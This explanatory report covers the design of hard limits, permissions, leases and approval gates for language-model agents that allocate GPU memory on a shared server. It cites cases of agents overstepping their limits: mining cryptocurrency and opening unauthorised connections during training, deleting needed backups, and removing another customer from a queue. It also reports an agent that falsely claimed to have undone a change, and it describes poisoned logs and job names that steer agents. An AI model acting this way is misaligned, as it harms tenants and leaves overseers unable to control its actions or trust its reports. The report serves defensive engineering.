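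On a chart, suppressed demand often looks like a flat top at the capacity limit. Real demand rarely peaks at the same number every day.

### A score that makes hoarding the best policy

An agent scored only on avoiding missed response targets has no reason to release memory. If a burst has probability p, holding memory for it lowers the expected number of missed bursts by p, so the score improves for any p above zero.

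In this example, the agent could load Team B's model on each of four mornings. As before, each hold costs $6.63, including Team A's loss, and each cold start costs $10. The chance of a burst is 95% on an ordinary Wednesday, 50% on the Friday before a public holiday, 10% on a Saturday and 1% on a Sunday.

| Mornings with a hold | Expected missed bursts | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | $15.60 |
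| Wednesday | 0.61 | $12.73 |
| Wednesday, Friday | 0.11 | $14.36 |
| Wednesday, Friday, Saturday | 0.01 | $19.99 |
| All four | 0 | $26.52 |

Four holds produce the best score, although one would be best for the organisation. The Sunday hold costs $6.63 to avoid an expected loss of 10 cents.

Counting Team A's missed targets as well would only partly solve the problem. Batch jobs have no response targets, so the agent could take memory from the other four GPUs without affecting its score. It could also rent more machines. The score has to include a penalty for held memory and for delayed batch work.

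Judging published comparisons only by missed targets introduces the same bias. Liu and Hu's most elaborate controller ranks first among their forecasting versions by that measure, but it used 17% more hardware than the runner-up, and the difference in missed targets was smaller than the variation between runs. In an *InferScale* (2026) test, a standard Kubernetes autoscaler missed its target in 60 of 61 seconds of a burst. A fixed allocation met the target, but only by keeping extra replicas running.

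People may discover hoarding very late. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month without checking the prices or the size of the data. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for something that should have cost about $30. An organisation that owns its server would not get a bill like this to alert it to hoarded GPU memory.

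Signs of this failure are held memory that keeps rising after missed targets have fallen almost to zero, and holds that the agent always renews. The failure can also occur without a language model. Although a fixed rule has no score to maximise, an engineer who adjusts its thresholds only to reduce missed targets will push it towards holding too much memory.

### Several controllers reserve against each other

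Many autoscalers manage one model each. Zhang and colleagues note that this works while there are idle GPUs, but when the hardware is full, several controllers may request more capacity at once, and nothing determines which model needs it most. Their system compares all models and moves capacity between them in small steps. Across seven traces, it reduced 95th-percentile response times by 12 to 79% compared with an autoscaler that reacted to each model's cache use. Part of the gain comes from its better measure of need, so the result doesn't show how much coordination alone helps. In an exploratory test in *InferScale*, running without tenant priorities lowered the share of requests that met their target by 27 percentage points when services competed for capacity.

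Forecasting also gives agents a reason to race each other for memory. Suppose Team B and a third team each have an agent, both agents expect a burst at 09:00, and the memory fits only one of their models. If loading takes three minutes, either agent could wait until 08:57. But whichever starts first gets the memory, so each benefits from starting slightly earlier than the other. At the memory price used earlier, a hold that begins before about 05:10 costs more than the $10 cold start it prevents, even if it harms nobody else.

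Both agents can be doing what their owners asked. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents pursuing individually sensible goals can produce a poor result overall, even when one organisation controls them all. They also warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. If two agents misread the same product launch announcement, both would reserve memory for the launch and neither would correct the other.

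Someone would have to look at the whole server, rather than one tenant's figures, to notice the race. The signs would be holds that start earlier each week while the bursts stay at 09:00, or memory requests that total more than the server has.

### Old readings and confused names

Any controller can act on old data. Team A's program fills 13 GB of its cache at 03:00, and a controller that still relies on that reading at 08:45 would treat the rest as safe to take. *MOLT* notes that memory use inside a replica changes within seconds, so even a reading from five minutes ago may be wrong. A controller may also keep adding capacity after an overload has ended if it relies only on the server's reported time to first token. Zhang and colleagues found that this number stayed high during recovery, while results from delayed requests were still coming in.

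Agents that use language models can also misinterpret names, labels and measurements. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists agents that mistake a test system for the live one because their names are similar, and agents that act on cached measurements. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an agent clearing disk space finds a backup folder named "active". It assumes that backups are being written there and deletes the contents, which are the only current restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. An agent on the shared server could likewise evict "team-b-prod" instead of "team-b-test", or treat a model as abandoned because it is labeled "idle".

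These are plausible examples rather than measured rates. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models in network and cloud operations. The researchers found fairly strong evidence for systems that read data and help with diagnosis, but much less for systems that change anything. Two of the studies they cover let models carry out changes, but only within narrow sets of tasks, and they conclude that neither supports broad autonomy in live systems. They describe the danger once an agent can act as a "wrong change at the wrong time" rather than a wrong answer.

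One useful sign is the age of each reading when the agent acts on it, which is easy to record. Another is a mismatch between the free memory the agent expected and the amount it found. This often first appears as a model that fails to start, which the on-call engineer is likely to see. If the agent evicts the wrong model, that model's users will notice first.

The agent's own account is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in public reports about coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. In one, a user told the agent not to modify existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have undone the change. Public complaints can't show how often this happens, and these agents wrote software rather than managing GPUs. But they do show that an operator should check the server's state directly.

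### Text in logs and job names becomes an instruction

A language model may act on the meaning of a job's name, which a fixed rule would treat only as a label. If someone names a batch job "critical-never-evict", the agent may protect it, although nobody with authority gave the job priority. Tenants can do this without being attackers, because everyone on a shared server has a reason to make their own work sound urgent.

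Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues present what they call the first security analysis of language-model agents for IT operations in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They show that an attacker can mislead an agent into harmful repairs by manipulating the monitoring data. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) gives the example of an agent that replaces an installed program with an older, vulnerable version. The attacker doesn't need permission to make the change because the agent already has it.

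Bilal and colleagues extend the concern to tickets, operating manuals and chat messages, which may be outdated or incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. They recommend that the agent confirm such text with an independent source before acting on it. For instance, a message that Team B's demonstration has moved to 08:30 may be true, mistaken or an attempt to get memory early.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests two measurements that would help here. One is the difference between the events that clients sent and those that the monitoring system received, which may mean that events were lost or tampered with. The other is whether a single tenant supplies a disproportionate share of the data behind a decision, such as 90% of the bad results for one tool. An operator could also look for holds justified only by text written by the tenant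 who benefits. Without such checks, other tenants would probably be the first to notice that one team keeps getting memory that its traffic doesn't explain.

### Using the hardware for something else

An agent may also use GPUs for a purpose outside its task, whereas in the failures above it is still trying to serve models. *Let It Flow* (2025), a preprint from a team affiliated with Alibaba, reports one such case. The team was training ROME, a language-model agent that writes code and uses software tools, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During training, ROME used some of its assigned GPU capacity to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

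The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and when the researchers checked the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that the researchers responded by tightening the agent's restrictions and changing its training. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions.

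The case shows that an agent can use resources outside its task without anyone telling it to. In their own account, the researchers interpret the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The case doesn't show that a deployed scheduler would do the same, because ROME was still in training, could run code freely, and didn't have the job of forecasting demand or allocating memory. An agent that can only load and evict approved models would have far less opportunity to misuse resources.

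Checks for idle memory would also miss a case like this, because GPUs that are mining cryptocurrency look busy. To catch this kind of use, an operator has to match the work on each GPU to a request or job that a tenant submitted, and monitor network traffic with a system that the agent doesn't control.

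## Setting limits the agent cannot change

A hard limit is a restriction that software enforces and the agent can't change. It works even when nobody is watching, which matters because most of the failures above are noticed late, often by someone other than the person running the agent. An instruction in the prompt to leave Team A enough memory isn't a hard limit, because the model may misread it, weigh it against another goal, or find text in a log that contradicts it. How much the limits need to cover depends on what the language model does.

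### Where the language model sits

In the most direct design, the language model chooses every action. *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller for chains of programs that prepare data, run a model on it and process the result. Every 30 seconds, the language model receives the current load and up to 15 past decisions with their scores, then proposes new settings. A validator replaces any proposal outside its limits with the nearest permitted one. It allows a change of at most two replicas per step, so a proposal to add three becomes an addition of two. Each program must have between one and eight replicas, with at least 60 seconds between increases and 120 seconds between decreases.

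SAIR needs the validator because other parts of its design favor large or unusual changes. While responses miss their target, its score includes a bonus that grows with the size of the change. It stores only decisions that scored well and discards about 30%, so it has no record of bad proposals that might keep it from repeating them. It also makes some decisions at random to learn from the results, 15% at first and 5% later. At one decision every 30 seconds, 5% is 144 random actions a day, all of which would be tried out on other people's work if the server is shared.

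In every test, SAIR had the lowest 99th-percentile response time of the methods compared. The tests used only two GPUs, though, and SAIR limits GPU computing time rather than memory. Its validator enforces a maximum of eight replicas but not the budget of $100 an hour given in the prompt, so the model can exceed that budget.

*ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model choose each action, for web applications made of many small programs. A separate predictor does the forecasting, because general language models are poor at it. The system also turns readings into labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", because a model may not reliably distinguish 80% CPU use from 85%. A simple set of rules then rejects obviously unsafe actions before they run. Such rules have to use the original numbers, because a label of "medium" for Team A's cache doesn't show whether a load would leave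 100 GB or 78 GB.

Adjusting a proposal, as SAIR does, works for replica counts but not for loading a model. Granting two replicas when the agent requests three is reasonable, but a program that needs 70 GB to start cannot run with 50 GB. The software should instead refuse the load and give the reason.

Asking a language model to make every decision can also cost more than it saves. *HELIOS* (Ding and Wang, 2026) estimates the cost for 200 services running on machines from three cloud providers. Reviewing each service every five minutes takes 57,600 decisions a day (200 × 288). At 3,000 to 6,000 tokens per prompt, this uses roughly 200 to 350 million tokens and costs $500 to $1,000 a day, compared with $240 to $520 for the machines themselves. The estimate assumes a separate call for every service, even if it needs no action. Ding and Wang say batching would narrow the gap but not close it.

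On the two-team server, sending a 5,000-token prompt every five minutes would use 1.44 million tokens a day. At the price their estimate implies, that is about $4 a day, or $80 over 20 working days. By the earlier calculation, an agent could save at most about $44 a month on Team B's morning load. Making one call each morning would cost just over a cent a day.

Ding and Wang use the language model to write the policy in advance instead. Over five rounds, a Claude model wrote 19 short programs. A simulator scored each one on recorded workloads, and the model received the scores before writing the next batch. The winning program is about 40 lines long, so a person can read all of it before it runs. It handles 200 services in two milliseconds. On the three sets of test workloads, its total cost, including penalties for poor service, was about 6 to 10% lower than that of a well-tuned simple rule.

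Mistakes the model makes in the simulator also do no harm. In one round, it overestimated the cost of interruptions about twentyfold, and its program spent $984 on machines, compared with $500 for the program that eventually won. The model found the error from the cost figures and corrected it in the next round.

However, a 40-line program can't read a message about Team B's demonstration. One compromise for the two-team server is to let the language model edit a table of expected bursts while a fixed program decides what to load and when. A wrong entry could then cause a needless hold, but it couldn't evict the wrong model.

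### Five rules that hold for any program

HELIOS runs every policy inside a layer of software that enforces five rules:

1. **Room for the peak.** A service can go onto a machine only if there is room for its 99th-percentile demand, or for its current demand if that is higher. Services that are still moving or starting count as already there.
2. **No premium services on spot machines.** Cloud providers sell spare machines cheaply but can take them back at any time. The services with the strictest targets never run on these "spot" machines.
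3. **A cap on moves.** At most 5% of services can move in one five-minute step, which is 10 out of 200.
4. **A minimum stay.** A service must stay where it is for six steps, or 30 minutes, before the policy can propose a move. After a move, it must wait another six.
5. **Drop or repair.** The layer drops any proposal that breaks a rule or replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If the policy crashes, the layer treats this as no proposal.

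Ding and Wang argue that these guarantees hold for any policy, even a hostile one. For a premium service, the layer removes spot machines from the list before the policy ranks the options, so the policy cannot put them back. The layer sorts the proposed moves by urgency and keeps the first ten, counting them itself. It checks for room against a record that includes services in transit. It also catches any error in the policy and completes the rest of the step.

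This argument has two gaps that anyone copying the design should close. A policy that loops forever raises no error, so the layer also needs a time limit. The simulator runs policies as plug-ins, so hostile code might be able to reach the layer's counter. On a real server, the policy should run as a separate process with fewer permissions.

The rules limit what a policy does, but they don't ensure that it works well. Two of the 19 programs moved services constantly while all five rules were in force. Both emptied lightly used machines to save money. Because every service reserves room for its peak, actual use across the fleet was about 15%, and almost every machine looked underused. The programs therefore moved services onto machines that they soon selected for emptying too.

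In the original runs, these two programs missed their targets for 61% and 29% of service-steps (a service-step is one service for five minutes). Ding and Wang then found a simulator error that let several moving services pile onto one machine. In the corrected runs, the figures were 7.47% and 2.50%, compared with 0.32% for the winner.

Each move takes a service out of action for two steps, so with a cap of ten moves a step, moves can keep about 20 of the 200 services, or 10%, down at once. An operator could have calculated this bound in advance without reading the program. In the corrected figures, the worse program made 4,142 moves in two simulated days, which cost 8,284 service-steps out of 115,200, or 7.2%, and accounted for nearly all of its misses.

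Ding and Wang also tested the winning policy with and without the rules as spot machines became more likely to disappear. The table gives the cost over three simulated days and the share of premium service-steps that missed their target.

| Risk of losing a spot machine | Cost with rules | Premium misses with rules | Cost without rules | Premium misses without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
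| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

In normal conditions, removing the rules cut the bill by 70% and barely affected service. At ten times the normal risk, premium services without the rules were down 97–98% of the time. They were on machines that kept disappearing, and the policy, with no cap on moves, kept moving everything. With the rules, misses stayed at 0.17%, but the cost roughly doubled because the policy moved other services to more expensive, stable machines.

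The rules therefore cost $512 every three days in normal conditions, and whether they are worth it depends on how often a crisis occurs. Ding and Wang charge $5 for every five minutes that a premium service is down. At that price, a three-day crisis without the rules costs about $253,000 in downtime, so the rules pay for themselves if a crisis occurs more than about once every four years. If downtime costs a tenth as much, a crisis would have to occur about every five months for the rules to pay for themselves.

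All these results come from simulation. The workloads and prices are real, but Ding and Wang had to assume how long spot machines last at two of the three providers, and they ran each stress setting only twice. The simulator doesn't model GPU capacity. The stress test removed all the rules together, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026), a survey, warns that a policy that scores well in a simulator may still break requirements or cost more in real use. The percentages may not apply to a GPU server, but the reasons the rules hold don't depend on the simulator.

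### A separate identity with few permissions

A limit works only if every route to the hardware passes through it. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, note that a cloud's command-line tools, code libraries and web pages all call the same programming interface. A check at that interface therefore covers all three, including routes that a check inside one of the agent's tools would miss.

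The agent should have its own account rather than an engineer's, with permission only for the actions its task requires. This prevents it from stopping batch jobs, renting machines or restarting Team A's program, whatever it concludes from its readings. Permissions should depend on an action's effects rather than its name. For example, Yang and colleagues describe how switching an Azure machine from standard to spot looks like a settings change but destroys the machine and creates a new one. Loading Team B's model at 08:45 likewise requires restarting Team A's.

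The part of the agent that reads the system can also have different permissions from the part that changes it. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits a cloud repair agent into three parts. An Observer plans but can't run commands, a Probe is limited to read-only commands, and an Executor makes changes using commands from an approved list. The Executor can also check the system again just before it acts, which reduces the risk of acting on outdated readings.

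On 86 test tasks, with both agents using GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 58.1% and the benchmark's reference agent solved 14.7%. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing. But AOI also differs in how it compresses and remembers what it reads, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separation contributed. When the reference agent used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 57.0% and did better than AOI on the tasks that involved repairs, though both language models are now old.

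The separation is still useful for safety. Misleading text in a log can't make the Probe evict a model, because the Probe doesn't have permission to. But the text could affect the Executor by influencing the plan, so the Executor's list of commands should be short.

In Kubernetes, role-based access control enforces these permissions. A role lists the operations an account may perform on each kind of object. For example, it can let the agent change the number of replicas but not edit a program's start command. Roles only add permissions, so a narrow role doesn't limit an agent that still has a broad one someone forgot to remove. The main drawback of tight permissions is that the agent fails at any legitimate new task until someone grants it the permission it needs.

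### A cap on total holds

A cap on the memory the agent can hold at one time limits hoarding and the damage from a bad forecast. On the example server, the cap is 140 GB out of 640 GB, enough for the weights of two models the size of Team B's. If bursts are expected for three such models on the same morning, one has to start cold. At the earlier prices, this costs $7.37 more than a third hold would have, assuming there was enough unused memory for it.

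The cap should count all the memory a program reserves. With vLLM's default share of 0.92, Team B's program would reserve 294 GB on four empty GPUs, although its weights take only 70 GB. If the start command sets the share to 0.25, the program reserves 80 GB, which leaves about 10 GB for its cache and working space.

A load should also count toward the memory cap from the moment the software accepts it. If the cap includes only memory already filled, the software can assign the same free space to two loads that start within the same three minutes. HELIOS's simulator had a similar error with services in transit.

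Kubernetes can cap what programs request in a namespace, a division of the cluster with its own permissions and quotas. If every hold is in one namespace, a single quota covers them all. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* gives the example of a namespace limited to four GPUs. This quota counts whole GPUs, so Team B's model would use up the quota while taking less than a quarter of the four GPUs' memory.

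HAMi, an open-source project for sharing GPUs, adds a quota for GPU memory. According to HAMi's *using resourcequota*, an ordinary quota counts each requested resource separately, while HAMi's accounts for the number of GPUs. Team B's program requests 17.5 GB on each of four GPUs, or 70 GB in total, but an ordinary quota would count only 17.5 GB. Eight such models, with 560 GB of weights, could therefore be allowed within a 140 GB cap.

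Kubernetes applies quotas when someone creates a program. Lowering a quota later doesn't stop running programs, so it can't free the memory they hold.

### Smaller and slower steps

A cap on each step prevents one bad decision from using the whole allowance, and a minimum interval between steps gives people time to notice a problem. Neither limits how much the agent can use in total. Under SAIR's limits, for example, a controller can scale from one replica to eight in three minutes.

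The minimum interval between loads should be longer than the startup delay. Team B's model takes about 160 seconds to start, so an agent that can load again after 60 seconds would act before seeing the effect of its first load. With one load every 20 minutes, the server would spend at most 8 minutes of each hour (13%) loading models, compared with 53% at twelve loads an hour. The agent can release its own idle holds at any time, because this only frees memory.

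When two models need loading close together, the interval forces the agent either to load one of them 20 minutes earlier, which reserves memory for longer, or to leave it to start cold.

Kubernetes can enforce the cap on each step with an admission policy, a rule that it applies to a request before accepting it. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes rules written in a small expression language, whose limits the operator can store separately as parameters. The feature has been stable since version 1.30. A rule could reject a jump from one replica to five, or a model that isn't on an approved list. But the policy checks each request separately, without a record of when the agent last acted or how full Team A's cache is. Limits that depend on either need a gateway, a small program between the agent and the cluster that records past actions and checks the current state.

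Both Kubernetes pages describe version 1.35, whose documentation is no longer actively maintained. An operator should check the details against the installed version.

### A guaranteed minimum for each tenant

Each tenant also needs a guaranteed minimum, because the cap on holds would still let the agent take the whole 140 GB from Team A. On the example server, Team A keeps at least 100 GB of KV cache, enough for about 74 requests of 4,096 tokens.

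This minimum is a compromise. If Team A had 90 such requests at once, 16 would have to wait, half as many as under the 08:45 proposal. At 03:00, when ten requests fill only 13 GB, the minimum sets aside 87 GB that nobody is using. A lower minimum at night would allow more holds, but someone would have to make sure the normal minimum was restored before the morning traffic.

HELIOS's first rule suggests one way to choose the number: reserving the 99th percentile of demand. The demand data should include requests that had to wait and predate the holds, because holds suppress recorded demand.

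On this server, a memory setting can enforce the minimum because Team A's cache can't shrink without a restart. The weights and a 100 GB cache take 240 of the 320 GB on Team A's four GPUs, or 0.75 of each GPU's memory. An admission policy or gateway can refuse any command that starts Team A's program with a share below 0.75, though the operator should set the limit slightly higher to leave working space. This limit would block the 08:45 proposal, which needs a share of about 0.68.

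Dividing the GPU itself gives stronger protection. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits some data-centre GPUs into slices, each with its own memory. The slices come in fixed sizes, and resizing them means stopping the work running on them. Slicing suits several small models better than one large model spread over four GPUs. For batch jobs, a queueing system such as the Kubernetes add-on Kueue can give each team a quota and let other teams borrow the unused part.

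### Leases

A lease ends a hold at a set time unless something renews it. This protects against forgotten holds and against an agent that crashes and never releases its memory. On the example server, leases last 20 minutes, so a hold that begins at 08:45 ends at 09:05.

Lease renewal should depend on real use, because an agent that can freely renew its own leases can hold memory indefinitely. At 09:05, a timer checks whether Team B's model has served any requests. If it has, the timer renews the lease. If not, it unloads the model, and anyone who arrives at 09:10 has to wait for a cold start. The timer has to run separately from the agent so that it keeps working if the agent fails.

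An agent could also get around the lease's time limit by requesting a new hold each time the old one ends. It could then hold 140 GB all day, or 3,360 GB-hours. To prevent this, if a model's last lease ended unused, the gateway can refuse another hold for that model until a real request for it arrives or the next day begins.

Kubernetes has a Lease object, which programs use to coordinate which of them is in charge and to signal that they are still running, but it doesn't free GPU memory. Kubernetes can also stop a job at a deadline, but it does so whether or not a model is serving requests. A lease on GPU memory therefore needs its own timer, which can be part of the gateway.

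A lease works best for memory that was free to begin with. If the held memory came from Team A's cache, unloading Team B's model doesn't return it to Team A. Team A's program would need a second restart to reclaim it.

### Holds that give way to real work

A hold reserves memory for work that may never arrive, so the system should release it when real work needs the memory. WarmServe does this by evicting preloaded weights when running requests need more room. Kubernetes has a more general mechanism. Each program has a priority, and the system can stop low-priority programs to make room for more important ones. If holds have the lowest priority, a new batch job can start even when the agent has filled its cap.

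Priorities don't help Team A, however, because it would still need a restart to get its memory back.

Low-priority holds also cause a problem when the forecast is right. Kubernetes fixes a program's priority when it creates the program, so a model that started as a low-priority hold keeps that priority after Team B begins using it. A batch job could then stop it in the middle of an answer. A low-priority placeholder with no model in it avoids this, because the real program can replace it at normal priority. But the placeholder reserves only the space, so Team B still has to wait for the model to load.

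One solution is to let the gateway decide when to release a hold. It can start the model at normal priority and unload it for other work only if no requests have arrived yet. Under any such rule, however, the gateway may release the hold at 08:58, just before the burst of requests.

The operator also has to control who can set priorities. Otherwise, tenants can raise their own, just as they can use a job's name to influence a language model.

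### No right to alter the limits

All these limits fail if the agent can change them. It shouldn't be able to change quotas, policies, priorities, the lease timer or the off switch, and it shouldn't be able to grant permissions or use another account. An admission policy can also read its limits from a separate object, which is easy to miss. An agent that can edit that object could change a limit from 140 to 640 without editing the policy.

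Other programs may have rights that the agent lacks. If the agent can submit code to a deployment system that runs as an administrator, it has an administrator's powers in practice. The operator should check every tool the agent can use, including those that seem unrelated to memory.

The simplest test is to log in with the agent's credentials and try to break each limit. The tester can try to load a third model, restart Team A's program, raise the cap and start an unapproved program on a GPU. If an attempt succeeds, that limit isn't yet a hard one. The test is worth repeating after software updates and permission changes.

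The drawback is that the agent can't adjust the limits on an unusual day. If a third model urgently needs to load at 02:00, someone has to wake up and approve it, or its users have to wait. People can raise the limits later if the agent's record justifies it.

### A version for one office server

A single server doesn't need Kubernetes. On a Linux machine, an account, a script and a timer can enforce most of the limits:

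1. Create an account for the agent without administrator rights. Keep it out of the group that controls Docker, the widely used container software, since members of that group can effectively act as administrators. Remove the account's direct access to the GPUs, which many installations give to every user.
2. Write a script that can do only three things: show the current state, load a model from a fixed list and release one of the agent's holds. Let the agent run the script with the rights it needs, but not edit it.
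3. Put the limits in a file that only an administrator can change. The script reads this file before each load and refuses anything that exceeds a limit.
4. Set a fixed memory share in each model's start command.
5. Let the script handle only one load at a time, so that two loads can't claim the same free memory.
6. Run a timer every minute, under a different account, to unload holds whose leases have expired unused.

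The script accepts only the names on its list from the agent, because the agent could use extra options to change the memory share. This version lacks automatic priorities, so a batch job may have to wait up to 20 minutes for an unused hold to end.

### The 08:45 proposal under these limits

When the agent makes its 08:45 request, the software compares it with each limit:

| Limit | What the proposal needs | Result |
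|---|---|---|
| At most 140 GB of holds | 70 GB for weights, plus some cache | Within the limit |
| 20-minute leases | A hold from 08:45 to 09:05 | Within the limit |
| At least 100 GB of KV cache for Team A | Leaves 78 GB | Breaks the limit |
| No right to restart Team A's program | A restart with a smaller memory share | Not permitted |

The software refuses the load or sends it to a person. The minimum and the ban on restarts both matter. A version of Team B's model with 4-bit weights would take only 35 GB and leave Team A 113 GB, which satisfies the minimum. But loading it would still interrupt Team A's service, and only the ban on restarts would prevent that.

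The agent could propose using the other four GPUs instead. If a batch job finishes before 08:45 and leaves 20 GB free on each of them, Team B's model can load there without affecting Team A. This may delay the next batch job, but the hold stays within every limit.

The limits also make it possible to calculate how much memory a failed agent can waste. If it fails just after filling its cap and nobody uses the models, the timer releases the memory within 20 minutes. This wastes at most 140 GB × 1/3 hour, or about 47 GB-hours, worth $1.75 at the earlier price. Without leases, a failure at 18:00 on a Friday could leave the memory idle until 09:00 on Monday. That would waste 8,820 GB-hours, worth about $330, and keep batch jobs out of the memory all weekend.

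## Which actions need a person's approval

The software that enforces the limits can either refuse the 08:45 load or hold it at an approval gate until a named person decides. A gate suits actions that are right on some days and harmful on others, for reasons the software can't detect. But every gate delays the action and takes someone's time, and people who get too many requests stop reading them, so an operator has to choose the few actions that should wait.

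### Four questions to sort the actions

Whether an action needs a person's approval depends mostly on whether someone can undo it, who bears its downsides, how large it is and how long it lasts, and whether the agent has done it before.

Some actions are much easier to undo than others. If the agent loads Team B's model into free memory, unloading the model frees that memory within seconds. If the agent takes cache memory from Team A, giving it back requires another restart. Stopping a batch job permanently destroys its unsaved work.

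An action's downsides matter most when they affect a tenant who didn't ask for it. That tenant usually knows things about its own work that neither the agent nor the operator knows.

The cost of reserving memory is proportional to the amount reserved multiplied by how long it is held. At the memory price given earlier, holding 70 GB costs about $0.88 for one 20-minute lease and about $165 from 18:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday.

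Experience helps predict an action's outcome only if the conditions were similar. Forty successful loads into free memory make the next one predictable, but they are little help in predicting what happens when someone restarts Team A's program.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has similar limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that by default blocks irreversible destruction and changes to shared resources or jobs the agent didn't create. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

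On the two-team server, the questions lead to this division:

| Action | Outcome | Who decides or is told |
|---|---|---|
| Read the server's state, or release the agent's own idle hold | Act and log | Nobody |
| Load a listed model into free memory, within the cap and the lease | Act and log | Nobody |
| Do the same for a model the agent has never loaded | Act and notify | The model's owner |
| Hold free memory while batch jobs are waiting | Act and notify | The batch queue's owner |
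| Evict another tenant's model after a week without requests | Act and notify, with an hour's warning | The model's owner |
| Rent a machine within an agreed budget | Act and notify | The budget holder |
| Shrink another tenant's cache, restart its program or evict a model it uses | Wait for approval | That tenant's owner |
| Stop a batch job | Wait for approval | The job's owner |
| Exceed the cap on holds | Wait for approval | The operator, plus any tenant who loses memory |
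| Rent a machine beyond the budget | Wait for approval | The budget holder |
| Change limits, permissions or logs, or run an unlisted program | Never | Nobody |

Once the named person approves an action, the gateway makes that one change. The agent's account doesn't need the access rights to make it, so the account stays as restricted as before.

### The rows people will argue about

Reviewing a load into free memory would cost more than a mistaken load, because the cap and the lease already limit the damage. Two minutes of review at $45 an hour costs $1.50, while one unused 20-minute hold of 70 GB costs $0.88. Some operators will still want to approve every load, even into free memory, because a job that needs the memory may arrive five minutes later.

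A model's first load is also less risky than it looks, because someone already approved the model by testing its start command and memory share before adding it to the list. The owner gets a notice to check that the model works.

Evicting an idle model without approval is harder to defend. A model with no requests for a week may be a standby for emergencies, so owners should be able to mark a model as protected. The gateway should also count requests itself rather than rely on the agent's count. With those safeguards, a mistake usually means one cold start, which costs about $10. Without them, eviction should require a person's approval.

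Stopping a batch job needs the owner's approval, even if the job saved its progress a minute ago, because the agent can't be sure that the save works. An owner who has tested the save can mark the job as safe to stop, which amounts to approval in advance.

The table bars the agent from deleting logs, even with a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, is less strict. TechInformed reports that it recommends quarantining an agent's request to delete logs until a human reviewer approves it. That makes sense for an agent that manages storage, but an agent that loads models never needs to delete a log. An approval gate would only create the risk that a tired reviewer approves a deletion. If a limit has to change, a person can change it from their own account.

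### Why the tenant who loses memory should decide

Team A's owner is the best person to approve an action that shrinks Team A's cache to benefit Team B. That owner knows whether the team has a demonstration at 09:00 or a quiet morning, and has a reason to read the request carefully. The agent's operator is on call and knows the system, but loses nothing when the cache shrinks. Team B's owner is a worse choice than the operator because Team B benefits from the change.

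GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Asking the user first would have been only a partial safeguard, since the other customer had the most reason to object.

The weakness of this arrangement is that Team A has a reason to refuse everything. If the chance of a burst is 95%, the hold costs $6.63 and prevents an expected loss of $9.50. Each refusal then saves Team A $4 but costs the organisation $2.87 on average.

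A payment between the teams can solve this. Suppose Team B pays for the memory it holds ($2.63) and gives Team A $5 from its GPU budget for each load. At a 95% chance of a burst, Team A gains $1 and Team B gains $1.87, so both have a reason to agree. At 50%, Team B would lose $2.63 on average, so it has no reason to ask. If the organisation doesn't want internal payments, a manager responsible for both teams can set terms in advance, such as a probability above which Team A must normally accept.

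When a memory reservation would delay queued batch jobs, one person should decide on behalf of all the job owners. There may be a dozen owners, each only slightly affected, and asking all of them could take longer than the reservation lasts. Every approver, including this one, needs a deputy.

### What an approval costs

If a person has to approve a load before it starts, the forecast must reach further ahead:

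forecast horizon = startup delay + approval time

Team B's model takes about three minutes to start. If approval takes 12 minutes, the agent has to predict the burst 15 minutes ahead instead of three.

He and Yu assume the 12-minute median response time for an on-call engineer; they did not measure it. Half of all answers would take longer, so a request sent at 08:45 would be too late about half the time. They also assume that 95% of answers arrive within 45 minutes and 99% within two hours. On those figures, the agent would have to ask by 08:12 to be ready on 95% of mornings, and by 06:57 to be ready on 99%.

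The agent can request approval the day before a burst that follows the calendar, but a sudden surge may end before anyone approves a response. In Liu and Hu's hardware test, load tripled and fell back within five minutes, so an approval that took 12 minutes would have come too late. For the agent to respond to such surges, people have to agree beforehand on what it may do.

If the approval names a start time, such as 08:57, other work can use the memory until then, so a slow approval doesn't have to lengthen the reservation. The gateway should check the limits again at the start time, because conditions on the server may have changed since the person agreed.

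Approval also takes people's time. A controller that decides every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. If 5% of them need approval, people must review 72 requests a day, which takes 2.4 hours at two minutes each. At $45 an hour, the reviews cost $108 a day, while the agent could save at most about $44 a month on Team B's morning load. The requests would arrive every 20 minutes on average, so 24 would come between 22:00 and 06:00.

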